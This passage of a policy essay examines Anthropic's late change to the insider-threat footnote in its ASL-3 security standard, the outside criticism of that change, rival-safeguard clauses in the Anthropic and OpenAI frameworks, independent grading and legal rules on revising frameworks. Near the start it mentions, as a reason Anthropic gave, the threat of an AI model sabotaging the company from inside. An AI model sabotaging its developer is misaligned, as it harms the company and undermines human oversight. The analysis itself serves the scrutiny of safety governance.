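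Anthropic argued that the danger from models that could automate an entry-level researcher's work generally came from the model sabotaging the company from inside. That scenario does not involve anyone stealing the weights.

The first argument is reasonable if the main concern is amateurs, who are unlikely to have an accomplice at Anthropic. But it also depends on how many employees have access, for which Anthropic gave no figure, and on what would happen to a stolen copy. One employee could put a model on the internet, where many people could use it.

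The second argument, that theft hardly matters for these models, would leave little reason to require any standard of protection against theft at that threshold, yet Anthropic kept the requirement. The argument is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic wrote in October 2024. It then treated automated entry-level research and a dramatic acceleration of AI progress as a single threshold, and expected to need security against theft by states, especially for the acceleration. Seven months later it required less than it had promised for the lower of the two. In the change log, Anthropic cites no incident, test or study from the intervening months to explain the change, and it could have given both explanations in March.

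#### The critics' view

*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (Greenblatt, 2025), by an AI safety researcher, objected on 23 May that Anthropic had lowered its standard at the last minute to meet it. Greenblatt thought the change might be large because Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights. If the phrase covered every way of working with the weights except through a tightly restricted interface, it could apply to a high proportion of the technical staff.

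He also doubted that the company could exclude insiders and still protect itself against organised crime, since criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. This is a strong objection to the wording, because under the standard the company still promises protection against criminals, who can use a stolen account whether it belongs to a "basic" or a "sophisticated" insider. Requiring a second person's approval partly answers the objection, since one stolen account would not be enough.

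Greenblatt sympathized somewhat with Anthropic's reasoning about biological weapons. He was more worried about automated research, because a less careful developer or a hostile group could use a stolen model to speed up its own work. ASL-3 security also had to be enough for every model up to the next threshold, so a standard that suited Claude Opus 4 might be too weak for a much more capable successor.

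His most serious concern was that Anthropic might have been violating its policy before 14 May. He asked why the company would change the old wording if its defences had met it. He listed several innocent explanations, including that the company had met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or that it had found a weakness in a late security assessment and covered it temporarily until the policy changed. He did not think the risk from Claude Opus 4 itself was very high, and he gave Anthropic credit for publishing its changes at all.

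The policy already allowed for the ASL-3 safeguards not being ready. In that case, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, and had to share their plan with the board and the trust. Anthropic could have launched on that basis and argued about the footnote afterwards.

#### Announcement, approval and outside review

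Anthropic recorded the change on its update page and in the policy's change log, quoted the old exclusion and published a marked-up copy. A careful reader could have found it that day, so "quietly" overstates the case. But Anthropic called it "a minor revision" to a footnote, which gave other readers no reason to look. In its article on ASL-4 that month, Obsolete proposed a better rule, that a company should clearly flag any change significant enough to go through the Long-Term Benefit Trust. By that measure, Anthropic should have prominently announced a change to the list of attackers that a security standard must stop.

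Neither the board nor the trust published its reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether anybody on the board asked how many employees the new exclusion covered.

According to Anthropic, outside auditors had examined an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Their audit is useful evidence about the controls, but it isn't a review of the decision to exclude insiders, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published one.

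#### The same footnote six months later

In November 2025, the footnote proved more important than a minor revision should be. Oliver Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a model's weights are no more secure than the data centres that hold them. Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams, and it ran its models in data centres belonging to Google, Microsoft and Amazon. If a senior executive at one of these companies backed an attempted theft, the company's spies would have physical access to the machines.

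Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. According to Habryka, Clinton then told him briefly that the May update had dealt with the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, also considered such an attack out of scope. On this view, an executive at a cloud company can count as an "insider" at Anthropic.

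Habryka had understood "insider" to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. He estimated that the broad reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought the American cybersecurity agency's definition of an insider supported his view, and he doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. But he admitted that he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with such access, whereas the footnote refers to access to systems that process weights. He had asked around and still did not know why Anthropic had worded it that way.

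Habryka and Karnofsky agreed on more than their dispute suggests. Habryka put the chance of an attempt by one of the cloud companies within a year at only about 6%, and he considered Anthropic's security promises unrealistically ambitious. Karnofsky wanted the next version of the policy to be clearer, and said the episode had made him doubt that so much specific detail was a good idea.

The haste seems to be more of a problem than the detail. Anthropic changed a definition shortly before having to comply with it, and half a year later a senior employee could not explain the wording. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive decides how to apply a passage that is unintentionally ambiguous. An outside reader who had seen a draft in April might have asked who counted as an insider.

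#### A verdict on the case

Anthropic weakened the standard just before it had to meet it, and gave reasons it could have given earlier. But it published the change and its reasons, and it kept strong controls on the people it had excluded from the standard. This justifies suspicion but doesn't prove that Anthropic weakened the standard to make the launch possible.

Three records would probably settle the question: Anthropic's last internal assessment of whether its defences met the version 2.1 wording, the date someone first proposed the new footnote, and the number of people who had or could request access on 14 May. An independent reviewer could read them and publish a one-line conclusion without helping an attacker.

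Anthropic has since moved a little in this direction. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of the company's Risk Reports, and it must approve the reviewer. Somebody other than management can now start a review, although this power covers reports about risk and not necessarily amendments to the policy. Williams and Freund had criticised the original version 3.0 because it required independent review only under narrow conditions and otherwise left Anthropic to judge its own progress.

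### When a rival has no safeguards

A company can sometimes lower a definition without rewriting it. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave themselves permission in advance to require less if another developer went ahead without comparable protection. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on a second dangerous model prevent little harm if one is already available elsewhere.

| | Anthropic, version 2.2, footnote 17 | OpenAI, April 2025, section 4.3 |
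|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures, and so poses a serious risk to the world | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards |
| Proof | None specified | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" it |
| Effect on risk | Anthropic expects its own contribution to be small | The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm |
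| Lower limit | None | Safeguards stay more protective than the rival's |
| Publicity | Anthropic acknowledges the overall risk from AI, including its own | OpenAI announces the adjustment and shares information to support its claim to be more protective |
| Further duty | Invest significantly in persuading the US government to act | None |

OpenAI's conditions are stricter on most points. Anthropic could act on a forecast about a rival, while OpenAI has to establish that the rival has already acted. The one advantage of Anthropic's clause is that it requires the company to work on the underlying problem instead of only adapting to it.

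Both clauses rely on the idea of marginal risk, the amount that one company adds to a danger that exists anyway. This is misleading when several companies use it at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five developers adds a 2% chance of a catastrophe per year. Each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they create a chance of almost 10%:

1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.096

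OpenAI's lower limit is meant to prevent this. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) repeated that OpenAI would stay more protective than the developer it was reacting to, and the framework gives avoiding a "race to the bottom" as the reason. But if that developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI can go nearly as low and still comply. The condition about overall risk should stop it earlier, but OpenAI assesses that itself, and the condition is easier to meet the worse the other developer's model already is.

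Outsiders would also struggle to check the trigger. A company can attack a rival's public product to see whether it refuses dangerous requests, but it can't easily find out how well the rival guards its weights or monitors its staff. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm facts that its competitors mostly keep secret.

OpenAI's framework has a second route by which other companies' safeguards can affect its own, and this one has attracted less attention. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. This is part of the ordinary assessment in section 4.2, which doesn't repeat the conditions of section 4.3. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence a decision without OpenAI announcing that it had adjusted its requirements.

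The use of these clauses is harder to check at upper levels without written safeguards. A company that lowers a written standard has to say which parts it is giving up, and readers can compare the two versions. OpenAI had not specified a Critical standard, so if it had used the clause at that level, nobody could have seen how much it had lowered its requirements. The framework also leaves open whether OpenAI could use the clause to end a halt, because it allows OpenAI to adjust the "level of safeguards", and a halt applies when there is no such level.

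Anthropic dropped its clause with version 3.0, but it can still argue from marginal risk. According to Williams and Freund, if a decision to go ahead rests partly on such an argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report that contains it. A reviewer can ask the same six questions about such a decision. The third question, what the company knew about its rival and how it found out, becomes particularly important.

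### What independent grades add

SaferAI, a non-profit founded by Campos, is one of several outside organisations that grade safety frameworks. In 2025 it scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks, drawn from risk management in dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. Hardly any company had set numerical limits on risk or said clearly which capabilities would make it pause development, and those are the gaps that matter most at levels without written safeguards.

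The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, grades companies more broadly. For its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, a panel of experts assessed seven companies on 33 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. None of the seven scored above a D for its plans to keep control of much more capable systems.

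One late change is hard to detect from a framework's overall grade, because rewriting a footnote hardly changes an average of dozens of criteria. Graders also mostly score a framework as it stands on a certain date. Their criteria would be more useful for detecting late changes if somebody applied them to the versions before and after each revision and published the difference.

### What outside rules demand

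Public rules could make the procedure easier by requiring companies to define safeguards for capability levels that no model has reached. Reviewers could then compare a later definition with the earlier one. The rules could also require companies to publish and justify every change.

Sixteen companies accepted the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They promised to set thresholds at which risks would be intolerable and to explain how they would identify and implement safeguards. A company can give that explanation by describing a process for choosing safeguards later. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds, which amounts to a default rule. The commitments call for public transparency, with exceptions for sensitive information, but don't specifically require companies to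 justify a revision.

The European Union's code of practice goes furthest on advance definition. Its signatories must describe, at a high level, which safeguards they would need at each of their risk tiers. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached, so they have to write something about the next level in advance. "At a high level" is a loose requirement, though, and some readers might accept a sentence like Microsoft's promise of further review. For every update, signatories must add a change log that explains how and why they changed the framework. They must send the full text to the EU's AI Office within five business days, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

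California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to describe its thresholds and how it applies safeguards, but not to specify safeguards for capabilities that its models don't have. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer complies with its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

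The law did not yet apply in May 2025, but Anthropic's footnote shows how much time the law allows. A company that weakens a standard eight days before a launch would have until 22 days after the launch to publish its reasons. Anthropic's own rule was stricter because it required the company to publish a change before it took effect. Neither rule would have given outsiders time to object before the company relied on the new wording.
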